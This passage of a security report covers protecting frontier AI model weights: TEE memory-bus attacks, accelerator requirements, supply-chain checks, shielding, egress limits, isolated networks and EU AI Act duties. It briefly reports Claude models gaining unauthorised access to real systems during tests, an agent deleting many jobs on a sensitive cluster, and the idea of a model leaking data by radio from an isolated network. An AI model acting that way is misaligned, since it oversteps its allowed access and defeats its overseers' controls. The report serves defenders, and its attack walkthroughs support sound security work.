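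Battering RAM changes memory traffic instead of only watching it. When the processor tries to use a protected address, the interposer can redirect the request to a memory location the attacker controls. Intel says this gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, which would let the attacker read any model weights a program kept there.

The same researchers had taken part in an earlier attack, BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded by adding start-up checks for misdirected memory. Battering RAM behaves normally during those checks. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that later, "with just a flip of a switch, our interposer turns malicious". A provider should therefore not treat a passed start-up check as proof that the machine is still secure a month later.

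### How the makers replied, and what has changed since

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but say their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the attack does not change this position and adds the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 to its list of affected processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations.

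The companies had documented this limit before the attacks, so customers could have known about it. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator of the building, and the exclusion covers that operator.

There is no quick fix for existing processors. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel moved to deterministic encryption to protect up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues say that protecting that much memory with stronger encryption will take more research. SecurityWeek mentions Intel's TME-MK feature as partial protection against Battering RAM.

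The Hacker News (2026) reported in September 2026 that researchers had broken both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with a new attack called DDRop.

In the meantime, customers can restrict which machines they trust. Some blockchain projects used to let any computer with a valid attestation join their networks, but have begun checking where a machine is or accepting only particular processors. An AI provider can do this more easily because it usually knows which servers it rents. If its key system accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a used server, extract the key at home and impersonate a protected machine. Restricting the system to listed processors, for example 400 in two guarded halls, means the attacker needs physical access to one of them.

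### What the attacks show about AI processors

The WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks all target the main memory attached to a CPU, and none of them reads weights out of a GPU.

TEE.fail affects GPUs indirectly. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to forge a CPU's attestation, then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Together, the two attestations made the system look like a fully protected AI server, but the researchers ran its workloads, including a web interface for a language model, without any protection.

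A provider that relied on such a pair of statements could send its weights to a machine that lets the attacker copy them. The NVIDIA statement was genuine but described another machine. The experiment didn't extract the GPU's own key or defeat its memory protection, so it gives little evidence of how well a GPU would withstand a direct physical attack.

Encrypting the weights so that only the attested GPU can decrypt them should prevent this trick. The attacker could still show the provider a borrowed statement, but the weights would be useless on his own machine. This requires a GPU that can receive encrypted data without relying on the CPU beside it.

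Outsiders cannot easily judge how close current products come to this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how NVIDIA's system works from information it calls fragmented and incomplete. The researchers had open-source code for only one component, a driver module, and had to speculate about some of the others. They reported the weaknesses they found to NVIDIA. A frontier laboratory that buys thousands of GPUs should ask for the missing documentation as part of the deal.

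### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker controls the host (the rest of the server, including its CPU and operating system). Data would arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the accelerator, and leave encrypted. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator would have to block the host's access to the accelerator's memory.

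| Requirement | What it should prevent | Gap in current products, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| An identity key built into the chip, and attestation that does not rely on the host | Sending weights to an impostor | None specified |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | A hijacked host reading the weights | NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's protected environment |
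| Only signed firmware and programs can run | Malicious code on the chip | Blackwell's code checks also depend on the CPU |
| Approved operations cannot be combined to leak data | A hijacked host arranging harmless steps into a theft | No mechanism |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Tapping the connections | None specified |
| Tamper protection for computing cores and memory | Probing the chip while it works | Makers exclude physical attacks |

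The GPU's dependence on the CPU matters more after TEE.fail, because an attacker who defeats the CPU's trusted execution environment also weakens the GPU protections built on it.

The fourth requirement, the least familiar, guards against approved operations being run in a harmful order. Suppose a GPU may run one operation that copies numbers between areas of memory and another that sends finished answers to the host. Each is harmless alone, but a hijacked host could use the first to copy weights into the answer area and the second to send them out. Firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system. Alternatively, a laboratory could merge many small operations into one large program and check that the whole cannot leak. This does not need the manufacturer's help, but it makes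 the software harder to write. The draft leaves open whether either approach suits research into a model's inner workings, where scientists constantly try new operations.

Manufacturers have to design these features into chips before production, so a laboratory can't add them to chips it already owns. The draft therefore advises buyers to require them in contracts years ahead and to test a sample before accepting delivery. The test should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. A small firm can't influence chip makers this way and can only compare what cloud companies offer.

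### Seals, sensors and keys that erase themselves

A tamper-evident device shows that someone has opened it, for example with a numbered seal across a server's lid or a coating that cracks when lifted. This helps only if someone checks the seal or coating, and by then a thief may already have taken the device's cryptographic key.

Sensors in the case of a tamper-responding device might detect a cut, a drill or an unusual temperature and trigger zeroization, the immediate erasure of secrets. Erasing the key is enough if the weights are stored encrypted, but weights already decrypted in working memory must be cleared separately, for example by cutting the power.

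Hardware security modules, the small devices in which banks keep their most important cryptographic keys, already work this way. Protecting an accelerator is harder because it draws far more power and needs cables and cooling pipes, each of which requires another hole in the case.

False alarms also disrupt work. If 10,000 protected accelerators each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, about two a week would erase their keys for no reason. A training run that used all of them would have to recover each time. A saboteur could trigger the same erasures by shaking a rack. The provider therefore needs a way to reload the keys quickly that a technician cannot use alone after opening the case.

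### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, a secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them inside one tamper-resistant box. The module would take in questions and return answers, but its hardware would have no command for copying the weights.

The main advantage is simplicity. A protected environment on an ordinary server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. Its memory would have one part for weights, which the provider writes once, and another for questions and answers, with only fixed circuits connecting the two. An independent monitor on the chip would watch for invalid operations. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple design has certain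 security properties, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

Nobody has yet built a complete module that can resist tampering by top state attackers. Gekker and colleagues think one is probably several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years to develop. The US standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140-3, is a starting point, but it was not explicitly designed to counter such attackers.

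The module also wouldn't prevent distillation, in which an attacker asks a model a great many questions and trains a copy on the answers. It could make distillation harder by revealing less with each answer, for example by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, but it can't withhold the answers. The module also wouldn't protect a model during training, because the weights it holds can't be changed, and training changes weights constantly. The provider would still need other safeguards for the training cluster.

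The industry, government and civil-society leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and the module eighth. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey of 53 specialists, found that respondents considered confidential computing and supply-chain integrity highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in either. Few respondents rated each topic, so these scores are only a rough guide. $10 million is a small fraction of the reported cost of training a frontier model, and the laboratories could afford to spend more.

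### Keeping tampered hardware out

Everything so far assumes that the machine was sound when it arrived. An attacker who can't get into the data centre may still be able to reach a server in a factory, lorry or repair shop. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* points out that someone could insert WireTap's interposer in the supply chain as well as on site.

The provider can make this harder at each stage of a machine's life.

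1. Approved sources. The provider buys only from manufacturers and distributors it has assessed. It keeps an inventory of who supplies what, which system uses the product and how critical it is. Using several suppliers stops one bad company from affecting everything, but very few companies make advanced accelerators, so the provider may have little choice. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme vets chip factories, but private companies can use it only through government contracts.
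2. Sealed transport. The sender closes each crate with numbered seals and sends photographs of them separately. A skilled attacker may be able to copy a seal, so the provider should also track the shipment and ask about unexplained stops. It can make targeting harder by ordering all its servers for general use, and choosing at random after delivery which ones will handle weights.
3. Inspection on arrival. Staff compare the inside of the machine with photographs of a known good one. For critical parts, the SL5 draft adds X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical tests. NIST suggests extra inspections when the packaging, the specifications or the factory changes.
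4. Firmware measurement. The provider compares the fingerprint of each chip's firmware with the one the manufacturer publishes. This finds altered software, provided that the chip taking the measurement is itself honest hardware.
5. Component records. The provider records the serial number of every board and memory module, which exposes a swapped part. An interposer leaves the genuine module in place, so the numbers still match, and only a photograph or a careful look would reveal it.
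6. Controlled repair. Spare parts go through the same checks as new machines and wait in a locked store. After a repair, the server gets no model keys until a second person has compared it with the photographs and it has passed attestation again. Anything that comes back from an outside workshop counts as new.

A provider that rents its servers can't do most of this itself, but it can ask the operator for evidence of these checks. It can also reserve particular machines so that it at least knows which ones hold its model.

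#### What inspection cannot detect

A modern accelerator contains billions of transistors, and no practical inspection can check them all against the design. If someone at the factory adds a small circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal, the chip can still look right under X-ray and pass every electrical test. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a backdoor could bypass all the other security mechanisms. They want chip makers to use anti-tamper measures during design and manufacture, though buyers would have to trust that the chip makers had done so.

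Checking signatures also won't catch malicious firmware if an attacker has stolen the manufacturer's signing key or a dishonest employee there has approved the firmware. The fingerprint will match the published one because the manufacturer published the malicious firmware's fingerprint.

Testing a sample works well for finding a fault that affects every unit, but it is likely to miss a few altered machines. If five accelerators in a shipment of 10,000 have a hidden device, and the provider examines 100 at random with a perfect test, it has about a 5 per cent chance of finding even one. To raise this to 90 per cent, it would have to examine about 3,700. The provider should therefore give its most thorough inspection to every machine that will hold keys or weights.

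A provider should also limit the damage from a device that inspection misses. A hidden recorder is of little use if it can't send anything out, and the SL5 draft would use hardware to cap the outgoing bandwidth of a Weight Enclave. For encrypted connections between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different companies, so that a backdoor in one does not expose the traffic.

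### Emanations and shielding

Some attackers may not need to touch the equipment. When a chip's circuits switch, the changing current produces a weak electromagnetic signal and small variations in power draw. Both depend partly on the data the chip is processing. Equipment can also give off revealing sounds. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on controlling such emanations.

In laboratories, researchers have recovered encryption keys and the parameters of small neural networks from such signals, usually by placing a probe close to a single chip and making the chip repeat the same operation many times. In a data-centre hall, thousands of accelerators run at once alongside cooling fans and large power supplies, and the attacker may be on the other side of a wall. Thiergart and colleagues write that states can extract sensitive information from electromagnetic emissions, but they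 cite no case of anyone stealing a large model's weights this way.

The size of a model is another obstacle. Even if an attacker could read 1,000 bits per second without error, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second, so keys are the more realistic target. An attacker who got one would still need an encrypted copy of the model, for instance from a stolen backup drive. The provider can reduce this risk at modest cost by putting its key system in a room well inside the building, away from outer walls and shared offices.

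The draft is much stricter for SL5. Red Zones need shielding against radio signals, and separate power conditioning so that nobody can learn about the computation from the electricity supply. Racks that run the protected models need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This reduces a signal to one ten-billionth of its power, the same reduction as moving a listener from one metre away to 100 kilometres away when the signal spreads evenly in all directions.

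Openings limit how well a shielded box works. If a worn door seal lets through one part in 10,000 of the power, the box provides 40 decibels of shielding rather than 100. Metal cables can also carry signals out, so they need filters, while optical fibre does not conduct electricity. A provider should measure the shielding after installation and again after any work on the rack.

The draft's second reason for shielding is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its computation to send a radio message out of an isolated network. The draft describes no instance of this, and the argument for shielding against human spies does not depend on it.

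It is unclear whether every SL5 rack needs the full 100 decibels, a question the draft itself raises. A laboratory could find out by measuring what a listener can pick up outside a working rack. It should do this before finishing the building's design, because heavier racks, wider doors and filtered power are hard to add later. A provider working towards SL2 or SL3 has better uses for the money, such as inspecting its servers and keeping the keys away from them.

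## How these safeguards work with technical security

Shielding a rack from eavesdroppers doesn't protect the weights if an administrator gives the decryption key to an impostor. Encryption lets a provider guard a small key instead of a huge file, but people decide who gets the key. For example, an attacker could persuade a key administrator that a server has broken down and that its replacement must go on the approved list before customers notice. If the replacement is the attacker's own machine, he gets readable weights without breaking the encryption.

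Physical safeguards depend on technical security. A badge reader checks a database before it unlocks a door. An intruder who phishes the facilities manager's login to that database can add his own card to the list for the server hall, set it to work only on Sunday night, and delete the entry record afterwards. Cameras, visitor lists and repair tickets often run on the company network, so one stolen administrator's account may disable several physical safeguards at once.

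A provider can reduce this risk by putting doors and cameras on a separate network, whose administrators sign in with hardware keys and cannot edit the logs. Adding someone to the access list for a room that holds model weights should require a second person's approval, just as copying the weights does.

### What each safeguard relies on

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What should catch its failure |
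|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Safe account recovery and clean laptops | Alerts about new keys; rejection of unknown devices |
| Help-desk checks | Accurate personnel records | A delay, and a warning to the employee's existing devices |
| Two-person approval | Two separate judgements; software that displays the real request | A limit on outgoing data |
| Encrypted drives | Keys stored elsewhere and released only to the right machines | Review of unusual key requests |
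| Badge locks | An honest badge database; one person per badge | Guards, cameras and comparison with logins |
| Escorts and exit searches | Attentive staff and genuine work orders | A daily count of drives |
| Limit on outgoing data | No other way out of the building | Port alarms and exit searches |
| Attestation | The manufacturer's keys and an untouched machine | Seals, inspection and a list of known servers |
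| Monitoring | Complete logs that an intruder cannot change | A second copy of the logs under different administrators |

As with the steps of a help-desk reset, a backup safeguard is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the one it backs up.

### Limits on outgoing data

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. It calls these limits egress bandwidth controls. The weights are much larger than the model's answers, so an attempt to send them out should show up as unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. Anthropic also says that setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

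Anthropic expected its limits on data transfer speed to become low enough, over time, to make it very difficult to steal model weights before anyone noticed. Its February 2026 risk report claims only that the limits make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. None of these accounts gives the permitted speed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says the company's next risk report listed ten controls, including this one, but withheld caveats on six without identifying which. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the limits work.

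Several other controls limit what an attacker gains from a successful deception. Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain weights, and privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. If a thief uses valid credentials from outside approved network locations, the system rejects operations on sensitive resources.

A limit set in software fails if an attacker takes over the machine that enforces it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to limit how fast any data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. They don't specify a speed, because it depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. The hardware needs its own locked room, since someone who can reach it may be able to run a cable around it.

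#### One terabyte by network and by drive

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 megabit (one million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A drive that writes 2 GB per second copies it in 500 seconds.

| Way out | Speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly limited connection | 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
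| Loosely limited connection | 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| Fast connection without a limit | 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| Drive plugged into the server | 2 gigabytes per second | 8 minutes |

The tight network limit protects the weights for 93 days, but leaving a usable port on the server cuts that to 8 minutes. Providers therefore need equally strict control of ports, removable media and exits, including an alarm that sounds when anyone connects a storage device.

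The 93 days is only a rough guide, because the example leaves out several things that would help a thief.

- Compression. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the time to 46 days, with some loss of quality.
- Several exits. A thief who can use ten separate connections, each with its own limit, needs about nine days.
- Partial theft. If a provider has customised a model that the thief already holds, he may need only the changes. At 10 GB, they would take 22 hours.
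- Other secrets. An encryption key or a description of a training method leaves in well under a second.
- Copying from answers. Anthropic reportedly counts about 10,000 transcripts of a model's work as enough for a successful distillation attack, if they also improve the copy. At 50 kilobytes each, these would take a little over an hour.

However, a larger model would take longer to steal, and a thief who wants to avoid notice cannot use the whole connection. A thief who used only 1 per cent of the loosely limited connection's capacity would again need 93 days.

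A bandwidth limit also restricts legitimate work. A connection of one megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text each second, or roughly 31,000 tokens at four characters each. If each conversation produces 50 tokens per second, the connection can serve about 600 conversations at once. This may be enough for a research team, but not for a public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or by sending only summaries of results. They acknowledge that limiting bandwidth works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary outputs.

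The limit also doesn't cover machines outside the provider's control. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, notes that the corporate spies Anthropic has promised to resist include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also offer Claude through their own cloud services. Anthropic says it requires such partners to apply equivalent controls, including insider threat protections, but it has to rely on them to guard their own ports and exits.

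### Isolated networks

Under the SL5 draft, a laboratory would also disconnect its whole protected network from the internet. Data and software still have to come in, so they would first go to a physically separate staging area. Automated checks there would look for malicious content, such as poisoned training data, and people would review suspicious items. According to the draft, these checks can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

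Only tested and signed code could run inside the Weight Enclaves, so researchers could not type in a few new lines and try them on the model. Experiments written by AI models would run on confined machines in the wider protected network, away from the weights.

A simple mistake can defeat isolation. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. A provider should therefore regularly try to get a harmless file out of its isolated network by every route it can think of, including a drive and a phone.

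It is uncertain whether a working laboratory can operate on isolated networks. In May 2026, Anthropic said early discussions had left it sceptical that this would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to test how much productivity its teams would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It has not published a figure for the loss.

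Anthropic had also planned to simulate matching physical controls, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans. The October update says the company focused on other work instead. Tests of the prototype can therefore show how isolation slows computing work, but probably not how much time researchers would lose travelling to a secure room and leaving their phones outside.

### One attack against all the safeguards

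Suppose an attacker wants to steal the weights of a model whose provider uses all these safeguards. He chooses an engineer who is allowed to request access to the weights and calls the help desk, pretending to be her. The table shows the rest of the attack.

| Attacker's step | Independent barrier | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Says he has lost both security keys and needs a new one | Call-back, manager's confirmation and a delay | The personnel record. Anyone who can edit it controls the call-back number and the manager's name |
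| Signs in with the new key | Only company-managed laptops can connect | The help desk, if the same agent can also send out a laptop |
| Connects from abroad | The system rejects unapproved locations | A bribed contractor, who can keep the laptop running in the office |
| Asks to copy the weights for a "backup test" | A second approver checks with the backup team | The engineer's chat account, if the approver uses it to confirm the request |
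| Tries to send the copy over the network | A limit of 1 megabit per second, and an alert | An administrator's account that can change both |
| Sends an accomplice to copy it onto a drive | Locked rack, port alarm, escort and exit search | The ticketing system, if the engineer's account can create a repair order |

Suppose, for illustration, that each barrier stops the attacker 80 per cent of the time and that the barriers fail independently. He gets through the four barriers before the copying with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. He then needs at least one of the two ways out to work, which has probability 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. The whole attack succeeds about once in 1,700 attempts.

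If one administrator's account can override all six barriers, and the attacker has a 2 per cent chance of stealing it, his overall chance of success rises to about 2 per cent. Adding a seventh barrier that the same account can override would hardly change this. The provider would do better to divide the account's powers, so that help desk staff cannot edit personnel records and those who manage the network limit cannot switch off its alerts.

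### Matching badge, login and device records

In this example, four teams each hold part of the evidence. The help desk has recorded a lost key, and the equipment team has registered a new laptop. The door system shows the engineer entering her usual office, while her account is active at a desk on another floor. Each record has an innocent explanation, but together they justify calling her immediately.

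The provider has to be able to connect the records. Its systems need synchronised clocks and a common identifier for each person, because one may know the engineer as badge 4471 and another by her email address. Contractors are easy to miss, since their badges may belong to the landlord and their accounts to another company. A few combinations deserve automatic alerts:

- someone logs in at an office desk without having entered the building;
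- someone gets a new security key and a new laptop, and asks for model weights within a week;
- someone opens a rack and connects a drive when no work order exists.

Applying such rules to everyone would produce too many false alarms. If 1 per cent of 2,000 employees forget their badges each day and follow a colleague in, the missing-entry rule alone raises 20 alerts a day. Restricting the rule to the 50 people with access to weights reduces this to about one alert every two days, few enough to investigate each one.

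Detecting an intrusion can take much longer than ending it. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip arrived. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights. However, several weeks would have been long enough to send out 1 TB at 100 megabits per second, but probably not at 1 megabit per second.

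Missing records also make it hard to know what happened. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents involved were monitored. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. Someone investigating a suspected saboteur would have the same problem.

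### Responding to a joint attack

Guards, network engineers and personnel managers can easily get in each other's way during an incident. A guard who confronts an accomplice may alert the person using a stolen account, and an engineer who reinstalls a laptop may erase the only evidence. The SL5 draft calls for an insider-threat programme that brings together information security, personnel security, lawyers, human resources and physical security. One person on duty should have authority to direct all of these teams.

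1. Stop the copying. The duty officer blocks outgoing transfers and new key requests, and tells guards to let no equipment leave. Guards should know in advance what the law allows if someone refuses a search.
2. Preserve evidence. Staff disconnect a suspicious machine from the network but leave it switched on, because turning it off erases its memory, which may contain the attacker's software. A specialist copies the memory first. If the machine is still writing weights to a drive, stopping the theft comes first. Someone else saves the badge records and camera footage before the systems overwrite them. Everyone who handles a drive or laptop signs for it.
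3. Revoke digital and physical access together. The provider ends the account's sessions, cancels its keys and access tokens, and disables the badge, visitor passes and pending repair orders. If it closes only the account, the accomplice can still enter the building. If it cancels only the badge, the attacker learns that someone has noticed and may delete files from abroad. A slower removal, like OpenAI's after it found the recorder, makes sense only while the company is watching a suspect.
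4. Check the model. Staff compare the stored weights with a signed fingerprint kept offline, and restart the running copies from a file that passes. They also look for changes to training data and code since the first sign of entry. If they cannot rule out tampering, they return to a saved version from before that date.
5. Check the hardware. Any server the accomplice could have touched gets no keys until it has passed the same checks as a machine returning from repair.
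6. Restore access and warn others. The engineer gets new credentials in person, and someone tells her plainly that she is not under suspicion, if that is true. The provider also warns its data-centre operator and any other company the attacker may try next.

Anthropic has built a prototype tool that could help with the fourth step. It runs alongside the company's production models and checks that their outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. The signing has caught one rare and harmless fault, but Anthropic reports no case of it exposing an attacker.

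The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked response plans for AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. A plan costs little to write. Rehearsing it at night with the guards and the data-centre operator would show whether anyone can cancel a badge at that hour.

### Costs in money, research speed and privacy

There are few public measurements of what these safeguards cost. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need. Its protections included more than 100 controls. Anthropic later judged that this standard had been feasible to implement. The staffing figure is useful for planning, but it covers all security work and leaves out spending on buildings and equipment. It also reflects a level of protection that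 isn't meant to stop the most capable state attackers.

Anthropic says that stricter reviews of code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped review routine changes, but it gives no measurements. Using a model as a reviewer also adds a risk, since an attacker who can deceive or alter the model may get a malicious change past it.

How much a control slows research depends mainly on how often it interrupts work. If signing in again takes 10 seconds and happens hourly, a researcher loses 80 seconds in an eight-hour day. But if each new piece of code needs two hours of testing before it can run near the weights, a researcher who used to try ten ideas a day can try only four, one after another. Training across several sites could slow down even more. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative solution, couriers carrying updates between sites once a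 day, whereas computers in an ordinary training run exchange updates continually.

Better tools can recover some of the lost time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting how many people can access weights on their own. Researchers would do their usual work through controlled interfaces. For example, a researcher could start a training run or measure a model's performance with a command that doesn't let her copy the weights. This also protects the weights from a thief using her account, provided the interface offers no indirect way to extract them.

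Joint monitoring also affects staff privacy more than any single log does. Badge records, logins and device locations together can reveal who takes long breaks, who prays at work and who met a union organiser. Anthropic aims to keep comprehensive central records of its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to look for concerning behaviour by employees and models. The SL5 draft leaves open whether the monitoring it calls for is feasible in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

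A provider can keep most of the security benefit by storing the records separately and joining them only when an alert occurs. Opening an employee's combined history should require a second person's consent and leave a record that the employee can later see. Deleting old badge data protects privacy but may destroy evidence of an intrusion discovered months later. Keeping detailed records longer only for rooms and systems that hold model weights seems a fair compromise.

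### What to adopt first

A small provider should start with its accounts, because anyone can call its staff. It can buy two security keys for each person, switch off weaker sign-in methods and write down the rules for replacing lost keys. Next, it should remove old accounts, restrict who can reach customer data and signing keys, and encrypt every laptop. After that, it should lock its office, set a rule for visitors and write a one-page incident plan. If its base model is public and it rents its servers, it has little reason to build its own limit on outgoing data.

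A large provider with secret weights should do all of this and then find every copy of the weights, because a network limit around the main store doesn't protect a copy on a researcher's laptop. Once the weights are in a few known places, the provider can cut the list of people with access and introduce two-person approval. It should then add the network limit, port controls and exit searches together, because each is easy to avoid without the others. Dividing administrators' powers costs little and should start early. The provider can link badge and login records later, since this works best when few people and machines need close attention.

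A provider that builds its own data centres takes over physical security duties that a cloud operator used to perform. Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security in October 2026 for this reason. Before the first servers arrive, such a provider should decide how it will secure doors and ports and handle repairs.

A provider facing state attackers should also complete the large provider's list, because these attackers can use social engineering too, such as calls to the help desk. Meanwhile, the provider should prepare the secure sites, accelerators and vetted custodians, which take longest to arrange. When the isolated network is ready, a finished model for internal use is a sensible first thing to move there. Its code changes less often than research code, so the network's delays do less harm, and staff can find faults in the setup before they move a training run, which costs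 far more to interrupt.

According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of software exploits. Until that changes, a provider can limit what a successful attack would yield by keeping fewer copies of its most valuable model and running it at fewer sites.

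## What laws and standards require, and how safeguards are tested

Providers make most of these decisions themselves, because few laws mention building access, help desks or staff vetting. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which covers physical security for the most capable models. US state laws mostly require large developers to publish their own security practices and follow them.

### The EU's duty on cybersecurity and physical infrastructure

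Article 55 of the AI Act requires certain providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The Act doesn't define "adequate". One of its explanatory recitals mentions physical access controls, but recitals create no duties of their own. The physical infrastructure must at least include the servers that hold the model's weights, but whether it includes a room where executives discuss the next model is much less clear.

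The duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can qualify because its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself. The duty will almost certainly not apply to a ten-person firm that adapts an open model. The Commission's guidelines on these questions are not legally binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

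The European Commission has also published a voluntary Code of Practice, with security rules in its *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate that it meets Article 55, until a formal European standard replaces the Code. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duty and must show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

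### What signatories of the Code must do

Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, a provider sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects. It must also account for the model's current and expected capabilities. The Code doesn't prescribe one of RAND's security levels, but adopting SL2 alone would not be enough, because SL2 leaves out insiders.

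Measure 6.2 requires safeguards that meet this goal, including those in Appendix 4, which pairs each aim with a specific measure. The table shows the pairs most relevant to deception and physical access.

| Aim | Measure named in Appendix 4 | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of social engineering | Email filtering for suspicious links, attachments and other phishing | Phone calls, false job applicants, approaches outside work |
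| Prevent unauthorised network access | Multi-factor sign-in, strong passwords, a separate guest network and other access controls | Phishing resistance; replacement of lost keys |
| Prevent physical access to systems that hold weights | Entry only for staff who need it; regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices | Escorts and exit searches |
| Stop hostile insiders from getting a job with access | Background checks on employees and contractors who can, or might, reach unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them | Repeat checks after hiring |
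| Make staff aware of insider threats | Training on recognising and reporting them | Whether the training works |
| Test network and physical access controls | Frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks), as appropriate | How often, by whom and how realistically |
| Test safeguards against insiders | Periodic personnel integrity testing | What such a test consists of |

Email filtering is the only measure listed under social engineering. It would probably have missed TA419's first emails, which contained no links, and it can't stop a caller from persuading the help desk to reset a password. But Measure 6.2 requires safeguards that meet the provider's own goal, so the list is best read as a minimum. A signatory that names criminal gangs in its goal should be able to explain how it stops them from gaining access through such calls.

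The check on job candidates should also cover a help-desk agent who can replace a weight custodian's security key, even if a contractor employs her, because she arguably helps run a system that controls access to the weights.

Appendix 4 does not include two-person approval. The closest requirements are to limit how many people have direct access to weights, review those permissions at least every six months, and keep a register of every place where weights are stored. Appendix 4 also contains little about research secrets. Its inspections are meant to protect systems that hold weights, so they might not cover a recorder hidden behind a conference-room television.

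A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. For example, instead of filtering outside email, a laboratory might use an isolated network that carries none. The signatory must justify the change in a Model Report, which it gives to the Commission's AI Office before or soon after releasing the model. The report also sets out the Security Goal, the safeguards and how closely they match guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office sees the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, but outsiders might never see it.

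The Code has two gaps. It requires an outside security review only if the provider's own expertise is inadequate, and a provider that thinks highly of its security team can easily judge that expertise adequate. The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense for protecting weights, since a thief could download a better model instead, but the same servers may also hold customer data that still needs protection.

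### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

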